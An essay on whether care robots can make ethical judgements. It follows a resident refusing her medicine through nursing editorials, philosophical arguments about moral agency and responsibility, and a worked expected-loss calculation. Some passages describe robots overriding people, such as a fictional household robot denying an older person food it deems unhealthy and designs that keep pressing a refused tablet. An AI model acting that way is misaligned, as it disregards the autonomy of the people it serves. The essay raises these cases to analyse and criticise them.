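# Can care robots make ethical judgements? Yes-or-no decisions, trade-offs, communication and patient dignity

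## The claim that care robots cannot make ethical judgements

A care robot is a machine with a body that helps with the physical, practical or social care of patients or residents. Some lift people out of bed, some carry trays and tablets, and some mostly talk. Interest in them has grown because care workers are scarce. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Dolls, humanoids and artificial caregivers*, cites an OECD count of five long-term care workers for every 100 people over 65 across 31 member countries, a ratio that has barely changed in more than a decade. But a machine that does part of a nurse's work will also meet situations in which somebody has to decide what ought to be done. Researchers in machine ethics try to make machines choose their actions on ethical grounds, but many nurses and some ethicists doubt that this can work at a bedside.

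### A patient refuses a medicine

An ordinary medication reminder shows why people doubt that care robots can make ethical judgements. *Robotic Nurses*, a Stanford University course project from 2010–11, describes a hypothetical robot whose patient refuses to take her medicine when reminded. Missing the dose will harm her, but she may have a good reason for refusing that the robot has no record of. If the tablets make her ill, insisting will harm her. Nor can the robot leave a reminder and ignore her answer, since it stands in for a nurse whose job is to make sure she gets proper care. If she agrees and then forgets, should the robot stay and watch until she swallows the tablet, or does that invade her privacy? When should it tell the doctor?

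Stripped down, this refusal case leaves the robot four options: accept the refusal, ask about it, remind her again later, or call a nurse.

The students write that human nurses manage all this with ease. A nurse notices a patient's facial expression and intonation, and if she needs more information, she works out what to ask. She weighs the good against the bad and judges how much good a course of action would do. The students claim that robots can do none of this, and that current technology only lets them "force a 'yes' or 'no' decision regardless of how much information is available".

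The same students also describe a robot that could do more than they claim. Pearl was a reminder and guide robot from the University of Michigan, the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, and residents of a retirement community in Oakmont, Pennsylvania, had tried it out. Its scheduling software, Autominder, stored the person's daily plan, tracked what she had actually done from observable activity, and compared the two to choose when to issue a reminder. It would remind someone five minutes before her usual television programme, because a reminder during the programme is easy to forget. The students describe this as calculating the potential benefit of each decision, so a robot of their own time already judged degrees of benefit in a small way, which contradicts the sweeping version of their claim. A narrower version still holds, because choosing a good moment for a reminder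 is very different from deciding whether to press one on somebody who has just said no.

The students saw some hope of solving the problem. They wanted a robot to check first whether it knows enough to make a decision. They took this idea partly from information-gap theory, a method for making decisions when one's model of the situation is uncertain. In their example, a robot carrying a load at the foot of a slippery hill has to work out whether it knows enough to choose between climbing and not climbing. They also cite Gert-Jan Lokhorst, a researcher who proposed giving robots a module that reasons about their own moral rules. In the refusal case, the robot would treat the patient's "no" as too little information. It would find out whether she has a fever or feels sick, and might then notify a doctor. The students thought such technology was many years off and wanted staff to supervise the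 machines strictly until then.

Lillee Gelinas, editor-in-chief of a journal for American nurses, asks in *Robotic nurses* (American Nurse, 2017) whether anyone can program a machine with a reliable set of ethics, the ability to assess a clinical situation and judge the correct course of action, and the capacity to respond appropriately to ambiguity. She writes, "Right now, the answer is no," but gives little argument for this. She names assessment, critical thinking and "high-touch" skills as the essence of nursing, and concludes that robots are care assistants and that nurses should call them nothing else.

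Her editorial closely resembles the student project. Both forecast 72 million Americans aged 65 and over by 2030, describe Pearl in nearly the same terms, use the phrase "reliable set of ethics", and stress that existing prototypes are only assistants. Both also put the over-65s at nearly 30% of Japan's population. That was too high in 2010–11, since *The Increasing Centrality of Robotic Technology in the Context of Nursing Care* (Gibelli, Ricci and colleagues, 2021) gives 28.7% after another decade of ageing. Gelinas may have worked from the students' page, or they may all have drawn on a common source. Either way, the two are closer to one source than two, and neither bases its claims on a test of a robot.

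The opinion is older and more widespread. The Truth About Nursing, an advocacy group, complained in 2009 about press reports of Japanese "robo-nurses", arguing that real nurses save lives with their critical thinking. *Nurses, Robots, and the Essence of Nursing Care* (2021), a nursing editorial, describes a conversation in which the writer assured a neighbour that robots might help with monitoring and simple tasks but could never meet a patient's needs in times of stress, pain and uncertainty. The neighbour was not convinced, having recently watched two nurses look after a critically ill relative and never talk to the patient. The neighbour's experience does not show that a robot would judge well, but it does show why the fair comparison for a care robot is with the care a resident would otherwise get, which in a short-staffed home at night may be very little.

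### Five theses in one claim

Making an ethical judgement means deciding what ought to be done in a case by taking account of the relevant reasons. The claim that robots cannot do this combines at least five theses, and each could be true while another is false.

1. Decisions are binary. The robot can record "refused" or repeat its demand, and has nothing in between.
2. Robots cannot weigh advantages against disadvantages. A missed vitamin and a missed heart drug look the same to the machine.
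3. Robots cannot respond adequately to what a patient says or shows. The robot registers the word "no" and misses that the woman is frightened, or in pain, or joking.
4. Nobody can build a reliable ethics into a robot. It may handle Monday's refusal well and Tuesday's badly.
5. The patient's dignity suffers as a result.

The Stanford University students make the claims about binary decisions and weighing trade-offs outright, and both they and Gelinas demand a reliable ethics. The concern about dignity comes mostly from nursing theory. Gibelli and colleagues cite the American theorist Virginia Henderson, who said a nurse must get "inside the patient's skin" and supplement the patient's strength, will or knowledge, and they ask how a robot could possibly do that. They also fear that heavy use of robots would cut patients off from other people.

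That last fear does not depend on how well a robot judges. If a care home used robots to save on staff, patients would lose just as much human company whether the robots' judgement was flawless or poor. Dignity (a person's worth, which calls for respect, and also the person's sense of being respected) can therefore suffer without any failure of judgement, so the fifth thesis needs a separate argument to justify the words "as a result".

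### What care robots settle without supervision

How much this matters depends on which decisions and tasks people leave to the robot. *Research status of elderly-care robots and safe human-robot interaction methods* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) sorts robots for older people into those that monitor health, help physically or keep company. Telepresence robots, which let a person elsewhere see and speak, are a fourth kind. Many robots fit more than one category.

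Robots for physical care lift, wash, fetch and carry. Zhao and colleagues report that some deliver medicines or clean up excrement without human intervention. The decisions these robots make themselves concern their route, speed and grip, and when to stop. *Advancing healthcare through mobile collaboration* (Wang, Chen and Xiao, 2024) describes several that work in hospitals, including TUG, which carries medicines and supplies and operates lifts over a wireless network, and Moxi, which gathers supplies and delivers medicines. A delivery robot's job ends when the tablets arrive, and someone else is responsible for whether the patient takes them.

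A monitoring robot needs a threshold for when a reading is unusual enough to raise the alarm. Chen's *Robôs cuidadores* describes one in a care home in Jiangsu, China, that goes from room to room, flags medicine times, reminds staff to turn bedridden residents and alerts the medical team to odd changes in heart rate or breathing. Setting the threshold is an ethical choice, because false alarms take up staff attention and a missed emergency can be fatal, but a person usually makes that choice in advance.

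The refusal case is especially relevant to social robots, which converse, remind, entertain and comfort, and choose what to say next without anyone checking it first. Wang and colleagues include medication reminders among the services of HomeMate, a robot for older people at home. For another home robot, Care-O-bot, they list "reminders not being heeded" as a potential limitation, alongside technical failures. This treats a resident's refusal as a malfunction. It may be one, but she may also have made a decision about her own body. A designer who puts both in the same category has already taken an ethical position.

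Telepresence robots raise the least difficulty because their operators make the ethical judgements. In American Nurse, Gelinas describes TRINA, a Duke University robot that nurses and physicians steer from outside the patient's room. If the patient refuses the tablets TRINA brings, the operator sees it.

In an older interview, Futurium's *Help for Professional Carers*, the machine ethicist Oliver Bendel could still say that care robots existed mainly as prototypes and did best at simple, standardised jobs such as reminders and deliveries. By 2026 they were at work in a fair number of homes:

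- In Seoul, O'Sullivan reports, a robot doll in a nursing home asks a resident in a childish voice how she feels, and encourages her to eat and to take her medicine.
- Shenzhen Nursing Home has brought in robots since 2019, according to Global Times' *How large is China’s companion robot market?*. One of them listens to a resident's stories and offers a short summary of her feelings, while a wheeled humanoid delivers necessities and folds clothes.
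- At a care centre in Wuzhen, also in China, robots bring food and medicines, as a resident tells the reporter in 24 Chasa's *Роботи в помощ на възрастните хора*.
- A Danish consultancy has been testing 22 Lovots, small companion robots that hum and recognise faces, in Danish and Swedish care facilities since August 2025. A Lovot cannot fetch water or give anyone a pill, as the article in trend's *Nähe auf Knopfdruck* is quick to admit.
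- Germany has Emma and Willi, two social robots for older people and the subject of Euronews' *Emma und Willi* (2026).

These are press reports. Global Times is a Chinese state outlet, Chen writes for Chinese state television, and the praise for Lovot comes from the man running the tests. The reports are decent evidence that the machines are in place, but weak evidence of how well they work. Even the enthusiasts make modest claims about judgement. Chen calls humanoids that could cook, clean and give complete care without supervision a distant prospect, and a Beihang University professor in 24 Chasa describes the present stage as collaboration between human and machine. But the refusal case can arise with a much simpler machine, such as a talking doll that urges a woman to take her medicine.

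### Four principles, and a newer kind of machine

Medical ethicists commonly sort the reasons in such a case under four principles from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Autonomy means that patients decide for themselves. Beneficence is the duty to do the patient good, non-maleficence the duty to do no harm, and justice the fair sharing of benefits and burdens. When the resident refuses the drug, autonomy is a reason to accept her answer and beneficence is a reason to try again. Non-maleficence can support either choice, depending on what the drug does to her and what happens without it. Justice matters a little too, since a nurse whom the robot calls to her room has to leave someone else's. The principles have no fixed ranking. Each is a prima facie duty, which binds unless a weightier duty overrides it in the case at hand. Michael and Susan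 Anderson designed an eldercare robot around duties of this sort. How much weight the resident's refusal should get also depends on her decision-making capacity, which is her ability to understand, weigh and communicate this particular decision.

Neither the students nor Gelinas could take account of modern language models. A language model is an AI system that learns from text and produces text. During training, it predicts the next word or piece of a word in an enormous number of documents, and a program adjusts its numerical settings after each error to make the right continuation more probable. Developers then train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, until it can follow instructions and hold a conversation. To use it to plan a robot's actions, engineers give it a written description of the scene and a list of actions the robot can perform. The model outputs one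 of these actions or a sequence of them, and ordinary control software carries it out. In the refusal case, the output might be a question, such as whether the tablets upset her stomach, even if no programmer wrote a rule for that situation. "Yes or no" is therefore a poor description of such a machine. The other theses are harder to dismiss. Sounding like a good nurse does not prove that a model is reliable, and a model works only with what the engineers pass to it. If they pass on only a transcript of her words, it cannot take her wince into account.

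### What the ethical literature has settled

In *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025) at the University of Potsdam set out to map all of the large literature on the ethics of robots in the care of older people. They searched four databases in February and March 2023, screened 1,518 publications and included 248. They defined an "ethical aspect" as any point at which a robot promotes or violates one of five principles, or at which principles or claims conflict. The five are the four principles above plus explicability, which is roughly the demand that people can understand how a system works and who answers for it. They found 60 broad categories of opportunities, hazards and unsettled questions across care recipients, care providers and society.

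The unsettled questions include whether social robots should have moral capabilities, and which ones. Others are closely related to the refusal case: when a robot may act without consent to protect someone, who should decide when a person is cognitively impaired, and "How pushy may a robot become" in reminding someone to take medication, which the reviewers quote from an earlier report.

Leineweber and colleagues describe these arguments and deliberately do not rank them. They did not appraise quality, because no accepted method exists, and a single reviewer analysed most of the texts. Their review therefore shows what people have argued, and a claim that appears in it many times is not better supported for that reason. The search dates from early 2023, so it cannot have found much about language models.

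Two of their conclusions bear on the nurses' claim. They consider sweeping judgements about social robots often misplaced, because most hazards and benefits depend on the device, the task, the setting and the people. They also find that the debate does not always rest on empirical evidence. Much of it, they write, exists in "the realm of speculative hope and fear", and many claims about outcomes such as quality of life lack sufficient support. Some of the disagreement is about the word "care". A robot can supply part of good care if that means getting certain things done. But if good care means the social and empathic exchange in which a nurse does them, most of the literature holds that robots cannot supply it at present, and a better decision procedure would not by itself change that.

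## What counts as making an ethical judgement

A resident refuses her evening tablet. A care robot asks whether the tablet has been upsetting her stomach, she says it has, and the robot calls a nurse. Most people would agree that the robot did the right thing, but they might disagree about whether it made an ethical judgement, because the phrase can mean four different things.

Saying that a care robot made an ethical judgement can mean only that it took the right action, however it arrived at it. It can also mean that the robot arrived at the action by processing the relevant reasons. For example, it registered a resident's refusal of a medicine, the resident's nausea and the risk of a missed dose, and would have acted differently if one of these had been different. A more demanding reading is that the robot acted on those reasons with understanding, so that it called the nurse because it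 grasped why nausea matters to a person. The phrase can also mean that the robot is answerable for the result, so that the resident's daughter could blame it, demand an explanation and expect it to make amends.

Understanding and acting go together in moral judgements because, according to AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment*, these judgements are where thought becomes practical. A nurse who judges that she ought to call the doctor normally feels some pull to do it.

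### Moor's four classes of machine

The philosopher James Moor classified machines by the role ethics plays in how they work. His lowest class, ethical impact agents, includes anything that can do people good or harm. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, give the example of a kettle that can burn your hand. Implicit ethical agents have some value built into their design. A cash machine, for example, pays out the right sum because engineers designed it to, though nothing in its program represents honesty. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, adds that designers can also build in vices, as with a slot machine that keeps people playing. An explicit ethical agent represents the ethically relevant facts and works out from them what to do, much as a chess program represents the board and the legal moves and calculates a good one. Full ethical agents, so far only human beings,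 can do this too, and they also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (their thoughts are about something).

A timed pill dispenser is an ethical impact agent. If it also locks itself so that nobody can take a double dose, it is an implicit agent. A rule-following robot is harder to classify because the answer depends on what its rules cover. A robot that follows the rule "After one refusal, wait fifteen minutes; after two, call the nurse" is an implicit agent, because any ethical thought behind the rule was the designer's. If the robot's rules refer to the harm of a missed dose and the patient's right to refuse, and it works out an answer from both, it is an explicit agent in a very narrow field. Formosa and Ryan think that engineers could already build narrow machines of this kind. Their example, which they admit is crude, is a car that, when it cannot avoid a crash, counts the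 pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the fewest because that maximises happiness. A human nurse is a full ethical agent, even when their judgement is poor.

Roughly, an implicit agent can produce right actions, an explicit agent also processes reasons, and only a full agent understands those reasons and is accountable for its actions. Moor recommended that engineers aim for explicit agents as the realistic target.

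Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, whose scheme Misselhorn also explains, use two scales instead of a ladder. One measures how far a machine acts without supervision, and the other how sensitive it is to ethical considerations. An autopilot scores high on the first and low on the second, while MedEthEx, a program for teaching medical ethics, does the reverse. Wallach and Allen call a machine's morality operational when the ethics lies entirely in the design, as with a child safety lock, and functional when the machine itself can assess a moral challenge and respond to it. For care robots the two scales are more useful than the ladder, because they show the danger of a machine that acts unsupervised with little sensitivity to ethical considerations. A talking doll that keeps urging a resident to take her tablets, and isn't programmed to deal with refusal, would be close to the autopilot on both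 scales.

### Whether rules can capture moral judgement

In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser set out to show that weapons which choose their own targets could never exercise moral judgement, however much the technology improved. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), reduces their first argument to this:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify moral judgement, that is, reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
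2. People cannot codify it.
3. So a machine cannot exercise it.

Nothing in the argument is special to weapons, and it would rule out a judging care robot just as well.

The first premise assumes that a programmer writes down every step the machine follows. Danaher replies that in machine learning the programmer supplies a method for learning from sample cases, and the machine arrives at its own principles. Formosa and Ryan make the same point with the board game Go, at which programs became experts even though nobody can write down how an expert picks a move. Language models are a more recent example, since no developer wrote a list of principles covering every way a patient might refuse a tablet. As stated, the premise is false. But the comparison with Go is a little too favourable to the machines, because a Go program can learn from whether it won, while a system learning to handle refusals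 has only people's opinions of its answers to learn from.

Learning ethics from data also has drawbacks. Misselhorn warns that systems that do this are hard to predict, and that it is hard to reconstruct how they reached a decision. In 2022 she wanted to confine them to strictly controlled laboratories. Language models, which raise the same concern, have since come into everyday use.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser rely on moral philosophers for the second premise. John McDowell argued in 1979 that anyone who applies a code of conduct mechanically, however subtle the code, will eventually do something that seems plainly wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgement consists in applying general principles at all, a position known as moral particularism. Danaher finds the premise plausible but is not certain of it. Misselhorn gives a better reply by pointing out that a moral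 machine needs principles to capture only part of morality. Even Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons, who argue that exceptionless principles cannot capture all of morality, accept that principles can capture part of it.

This seems right for a medication round. The robot has four options, and one is to refer the problem to a human. A rulebook that covered ordinary refusals and sent the odd ones to a nurse could work well even if McDowell is correct, provided the robot can tell an odd refusal from an ordinary one. His objection still has some force, because noticing that a case is unusual may itself take judgement.

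### Whether a machine acts for reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have a second argument, meant to apply even if machines come to decide as well as people do. They say that acting morally means doing the right thing for the right reasons. To act for a reason, an agent must have some attitude towards it, such as believing that it counts in favour of the action. They argue that machines have no such attitudes, so they never act for reasons.

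The premise about attitudes can be disputed. On the standard theory, which goes back to David Hume, a reason for action combines a belief with a desire or something like one. The nurse believes the tablet prevents strokes, and she wants the resident not to have a stroke. Daniel Dennett held that we may ascribe beliefs and desires to anything whose behaviour we can best predict that way, including a chess computer that "wants" to win. Misselhorn thinks this standard is too easy to meet, since it ignores what goes on inside the machine. She requires internal states that function like beliefs and desires, which she calls quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. If a robot has stored "this tablet makes her sick" and has the goal of sparing the resident distress, and the two together cause it to call the nurse, it has something close to a reason.

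John Searle's Chinese Room is the classic argument that a machine does not understand the reasons it processes. Searle imagines himself in a room, answering notes in Chinese by looking up the symbols in a manual. The people outside think he knows Chinese, but he does not understand a word. Misselhorn grants that machines may be in the same position. In her account, machines' quasi-beliefs are enough for processing reasons, but she does not claim that they amount to full moral agency.

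Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, define moral agency without reference to minds. For them, an agent is anything that, at a chosen level of description, responds to its surroundings, can change its state without a prompt, and can change the rules by which it changes state. People then set a threshold on its observable behaviour. The agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any of them violates it. A care home might set the threshold at no more than two reminders for each dose and no tablets hidden in food, and an inspector could check the robot's log against it. This is useful, but it is a thin account of ethical judgement, because the person who chose two reminders rather than five made the judgement. Few nurses would accept the same standard for themselves, since a single lapse would make them evil.

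The remaining premise is that right reasons matter even if the results are good. In war, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser can appeal to just war theory, which requires right intentions. Danaher tests the premise with invented figures in which a soldier of sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20% of the time and a machine that cannot use moral reasons does so 5% of the time. Critics of the argument see little reason to prefer the soldier. Simpson (2024) also judges the argument unsound in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*.

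The comparison applies only partly to care. Danaher separates empirical mistakes, such as overlooking a relevant fact, from moral mistakes in judging and practical mistakes in carrying out a decision. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser concede that weapons may make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than soldiers. A care robot may well make more empirical mistakes than a nurse, because the facts it needs include whether a patient is frightened.

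### Standing behind a judgement

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that arguments about programming overlook what is distinctive about ethics. *Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021) draws on the work of Raimond Gaita and starts from the premise that an ethical problem belongs to a particular person. Sparrow imagines three men who take advice. Brian uses an app to work out his mortgage and Charles lets a mechanic diagnose his car, and nobody thinks less of them for it. Adam has to decide whether doctors should stop treating his father, who is in a coma. If they stop, his father's organs could save three people; if they continue, his father will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Adam consults an app that can replicate the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it suggests, and sleeps well. Sparrow thinks Adam has hardly thought at all, and that the decision remains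 his, whatever the app told him.

That is a fair verdict on Adam, but the refusal case is different. The resident decides whether to swallow the tablet, and the robot need not make that decision for her. The robot has to choose how to respond, and nurses often make that choice by following a procedure that somebody else wrote. The person most like Adam is the manager who buys the robot so that she no longer has to think about refusals.

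Sparrow's next premise is that the weight of a moral claim depends partly on who makes it. A sentiment that is banal on a tea towel can carry weight when it comes from someone who stands by it and whose life shows that they know what they are talking about. But this premise concerns how seriously we should take someone's advice, and Sparrow himself holds that nobody can make an ethical decision correct just by approving of it. So a robot without any authority could still respond correctly to a refusal. He also accepts that designers can build machines whose choices have better consequences and convey more respect. His point is stronger when the robot tries to persuade, because "You really ought to take this" is moral advice, and nobody's experience supports it when a robot says it.

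Sparrow argues that machines cannot acquire moral authority because they have no lives in which to show what they have understood, and no faces or bodies expressive enough for us to tell real remorse from imitation. He concludes that nothing could distinguish a wise machine from a foolish one, so neither word applies. Floridi and Sanders could accept this argument but deny that it matters, because their account of morality doesn't require mental states. One could also reply that a robot's record shows whether it is reliable. Sparrow denies that moral authority is a matter of reliability, and he may be right, but a patient might still prefer reliability to moral authority.

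A later version of the argument has a less demanding condition. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) argues that a machine's output can justify a belief or an action only where one or more people accept responsibility for it. A care home could meet that condition.

*Social Assistive Robots in Healthcare* (Andtfolk and Estman, 2026) applies a nursing theory, Katie Eriksson's caritative caring theory, in which caring is a response of love and compassion to a suffering person and requires more than performing tasks. In this theory, responsibility means responding to that person and answering for what one has done within the relationship. It also requires what Eriksson calls ethical freedom, the freedom to choose whatever will promote this patient's good. Andtfolk and Estman say that robots execute programmed functions towards goals set by other people, so they cannot care in the full sense,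 though they can support people who do.

Much of this argument follows from its definition of caring, which someone who counts competent help as care need not accept. Whether care requires feeling is a separate question. One reply to the premise about responsibility is Wallach and Allen's concept of functional morality, in which a machine can assess and respond to a moral challenge while a human caregiver remains responsible. The description of robots as executing programmed functions fits a scripted machine better than one that runs on a language model, though the goals of both come from outside.

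Nurses also work towards goals that other people set, but they can refuse. *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* (Psychology of Technology Institute, 2019) describes such a refusal in a case from Michael Laakasuo and colleagues. A chief physician orders an experienced nurse to medicate an unwilling patient. The nurse declines out of concern for the patient's autonomy, knowing that the patient can do without the drug. A robot could decline the same order if its designers had given the patient's refusal enough weight. But the designers would then be the ones taking the moral stand, and they would have to defend it to the physician.

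### A nurse without conviction and a robot that agrees with ethicists

A nurse might follow the protocol without believing in it. When the resident refuses, she asks why, writes down the answer, comes back in half an hour and informs the doctor, because the protocol requires it and she wants to go home. She does the right thing. She processes few reasons herself, since the people who wrote the protocol did most of that for her, and she doesn't act for the reasons behind it. Kant's example of this was the prudent merchant, who deals honestly because it suits him. Misselhorn places explicit ethical machines somewhere between that merchant and a person who acts from duty, so on this shift the nurse may be closer to the merchant than a well-designed robot would be. She is still fully answerable. Her manager can discipline her, and the family can complain about her. She also keeps the ability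 to understand, and might use it if the resident started to cry.

The other test case is a robot whose verdicts always match those of ethicists. Its actions are right only to the extent that the ethicists are right, and Sparrow points out that most people once accepted slavery. We can't be sure that the robot processes the relevant reasons, because it could be responding to some feature of the cases that happens to accompany the right answer. Its agreement with ethicists is not evidence that it understands anything, and it would make no sense to punish it.

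A person can be answerable for a judgement she barely made, as the nurse is. People accept this in hospitals every day, so they cannot reject the robot merely because it acts without conviction. If a resident had to choose between the nurse and the robot for the night, the sensible choice would depend on how often something happens that no protocol covers, and on whether the robot could reach a human when it did.

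### The dispute over building moral machines

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) present the best-known case against building robots to make ethical decisions. They define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons morally about more than safety, without live human input. They examine the reasons machine ethicists give for building one and find none of them good enough.

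One reason given for building robots that can reason about ethics is that robots are entering hospitals and homes anyway and will inevitably need ethics. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that being in a morally charged situation is different from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home is often in such situations, but people train it to be safe and don't expect it to reason about ethics. Similarly, Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls, alerts the operator when a caller's speech and breathing suggest a heart attack, and the operator decides what to do. Another reason given is that ethics would stop robots from hurting people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that lawn mowers were made safer with a guard over the blades, and they want engineers to say "safe" if that is all they mean by "moral". Others argue that robots need ethics because complex ones will do things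 nobody foresaw, but the two reply that people can keep such robots out of places where surprises are dangerous. They want commercial development of robots that reason about ethics to stop until somebody offers better reasons for it.

Formosa and Ryan reply by answering nine objections to moral machines and defending seven reasons for building them. They answer the objection that people disagree too much about ethics to program it by arguing that health care already has broad, if incomplete, agreement on principles. They also want the debate to move from moral machines in general to particular machines, settings and purposes.

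Misselhorn's reply bears most directly on care. She argues that safety is only one value, and that it can conflict with autonomy in the care of older people. She mentions a Swedish television series, *Real Humans*, in which a household robot denies an older person food or drink that it classes as unhealthy. A robot built only for safety would press the tablet on the resident every time, because its design would give it no reason to let her refuse. Misselhorn partly agrees with the critics about inevitability. She says that we need moral machines only if we choose to use unsupervised machines in such places, and that we can decide not to.

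The dispute is partly about what counts as an "artificial moral agent". Fossa, Neely and colleagues (2019), who defended machine ethics against van Wynsberghe and Robbins, include implicitly ethical machines, while Formosa and Ryan include only explicit and full ethical agents. These defenders would therefore disagree about whether a robot with a scripted response to refusals qualifies. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, object that neither van Wynsberghe and Robbins nor Formosa and Ryan argue from a definite ethical school. Using Aristotle's ethics, they agree that nobody needs such machines, but they also favour Formosa and Ryan's attention to context.

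The dog and Corti suggest an alternative for the refusal case. The robot could remind the patient, report every refusal to a nurse, and decide nothing itself. Where a nurse is always close by, that may be the best design. But if one nurse covers a whole floor, the calls would be constant, and the home would soon want the robot to filter them. Once the robot chooses which refusals to report, it has a moral role, even if the manufacturer calls it something else.

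### Who answers for a robot's error

Suppose the filter fails. A resident refuses a drug that prevents blood clots, the robot accepts the refusal without calling anyone, and the resident has a stroke during the night.

Few people in this debate think the robot should answer for its decisions. Misselhorn holds that responsibility requires free will and intentionality, which her functional agents lack. Floridi and Sanders separate whether an agent acts well from whether it is responsible, so their account does not require the robot to deserve blame. Kenneth Himma, in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, makes accountability a condition of being a moral agent. He could agree with Floridi and Sanders on every fact about a robot and still disagree about whether to call it a moral agent.

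Responsibility therefore falls on people. According to Sparrow, it falls on the designers, the users or both, even when they could not have anticipated the situation, and if the stakes are high enough, this may be a strong reason not to use the machine. Andtfolk and Estman name caregivers, designers and institutions. None of them explains how to divide the responsibility. In the stroke case, the designer chose when the robot would call for help, the manager put it on a floor with one nurse, and the doctor may never have marked the drug as critical. Each could blame the others. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when nobody can fairly be blamed for what a machine did. Here several people could be blamed, but the family may still get no clear answer. The home can prevent some of this by naming someone responsible for the robot's settings before it starts work.

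Misselhorn also argues that we should speak of relying on a robot rather than trusting it, because trust leaves us open to feeling betrayed, and only a responsible party can betray us. The care home is a responsible party, so the resident's daughter can still feel betrayed by it.

### Which senses matter to the patient

The claim that robots cannot make ethical judgements matters most to the resident if it means that they will do the wrong thing when she refuses. It matters almost as much if it means that they cannot process the reasons, because no designer can foresee every refusal, and a robot that misses what is relevant will eventually fail on a new one. Neither version of the claim follows from the arguments about authority or right reasons, so people have to test robots on cases to find out whether either is true.

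She also needs someone answerable to receive complaints, explain what happened and make changes. The robot cannot be that person and does not need to be.

If making an ethical judgement requires understanding, present machines probably can't do it, though it is less clear whether this harms the patient. A robot that does not understand why nausea matters may handle it badly, in which case tests of its responses should reveal the problem. The patient may also want whoever hears her "no" to understand what it means to her. If so, she would still be missing something even if the robot responded correctly every time.

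## Yes-or-no decisions and the option to ask

On a medication round, a nurse either gives each dose or doesn't, even if she first spends ten minutes finding out why a resident doesn't want her tablet. A robot whose last step is also a choice between two options is not a worse decision-maker than the nurse for that reason alone. The Stanford students' complaint that robots force a yes or no must therefore be about something that happens before the final choice.

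### Actions, rules and representations

An action is binary if there are only two possibilities, such as the resident getting the dose or not getting it. A rule is binary if it sorts every action into permitted and forbidden, as "always accept a refusal" does. A representation is binary if it describes the situation with only two values, such as "taken" and "not taken", and doesn't record how bad a missed dose would be or the robot's confidence level.

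A care robot cannot avoid binary actions. Binary rules can do damage, because a rule like "always accept a refusal" treats a vitamin and a heart drug alike. Some binary rules are still good, such as never pushing a tablet into someone's mouth, which a robot should not reconsider each evening. Recording a situation in only two categories does the most damage, because even a subtle rule cannot use a distinction that the robot never recorded.

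Robots moved beyond binary representations some time ago. Autominder, the scheduling software on the reminder robot Pearl, used a person's habits to estimate how likely a reminder was to succeed. According to *Coping with Prospective Memory Failures* (2016), it also decided whether to remind someone at all, took account of the reminders it had already given, and revised the person's plan during the day so that activities did not clash. The Stanford University students report that residents appreciated the considerate timing. But a tablet left in its box looks the same whether a woman has forgotten it or decided against taking it.

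A more recent design varies how much help the robot gives. In *Assist-As-Needed*, Gangaraju, Inaparthy and colleagues (2025) programmed Pepper, a humanoid robot, to help people with dementia take their medicines. Pepper starts with a spoken reminder, adds gestures if that is not enough, and finally leads the person to the bottle and talks her through each step. The participants in the first study were healthy adults and people who work in dementia care. Pepper has more options than yes or no, but they differ only in how much help it gives. Gangaraju and colleagues measure success by whether the person completes the task, and their instructions to the language model treat reluctance as something to handle while keeping her motivated to finish. The task would count as unfinished even if a resident had a good reason to refuse.

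### How an estimate becomes a decision

A robot can use a threshold to turn a graded estimate into an action. Suppose a resident refuses a dose, and the robot estimates a 0.25 chance that missing it will harm them. On an arbitrary scale of how bad each outcome is, the harm scores 10 and calling a nurse against the resident's wish scores 3. Assume also that the nurse would prevent the harm. Accepting the refusal then scores 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 on average, and calling the nurse scores 3, so the robot should accept the refusal.

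Calling has the lower expected penalty once the chance of harm rises above 3 ÷ 10, or 0.3. In general, the threshold is the penalty for calling divided by the penalty for the harm. If the penalty for the harm were 20, the threshold would drop to 0.15, and the same estimate would then be high enough for the robot to call a nurse. So a designer who sets the threshold is judging how much an unwanted visit matters compared with, say, a stroke. The example assumes that both can be measured on one scale, but whether they can is a harder question.

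### What a question is worth

The robot can also ask the resident a question before it decides whether to accept her refusal or call the nurse. Suppose that asking carries a penalty of 0.5 for bothering her, and that her answer settles whether the missed dose will harm her. Three times in four she is safe, and the robot accepts her refusal. One time in four she is in danger, and it calls the nurse, which carries a penalty of 3. The average penalty is 0.5 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.25, half the penalty for accepting without asking.

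With an answer this good, the robot should ask across a wide range of estimates of *p*, the chance of harm. The expected loss is 10*p* for accepting, 3 for calling, and 0.5 + 3*p* for asking, so asking has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between about 0.07 and 0.83. Outside that range, the robot is already sure enough that asking would waste her time.

Real answers are less reliable. She may say she feels fine because she wants the robot to go away, she may be confused, or the robot may mishear her. Suppose her answer is right with probability *r*, whether or not she is in danger, and the robot always follows it. The average loss is then 5.25 − 4*r*.

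| What the robot does | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Calls the nurse at once | 3.00 |
| Accepts at once | 2.50 |
| Asks, answer always right | 1.25 |
| Asks, answer right 80% of the time | 2.05 |
| Asks, answer right 70% of the time | 2.45 |
| Asks, answer right 60% of the time | 2.85 |

Below about 69% reliability, asking and then following the answer is worse than accepting without asking. False reassurance is the worse of the two kinds of wrong answer. It adds 7 to the loss, because the robot incurs a harm of 10 instead of the loss of 3 from a call, while a false alarm adds 3 for an unnecessary visit. The robot can also misjudge how reliable the answers are. If it assumes 95% when the true figure is 60%, it calculates an average loss of 1.45, but the actual average is 2.85.

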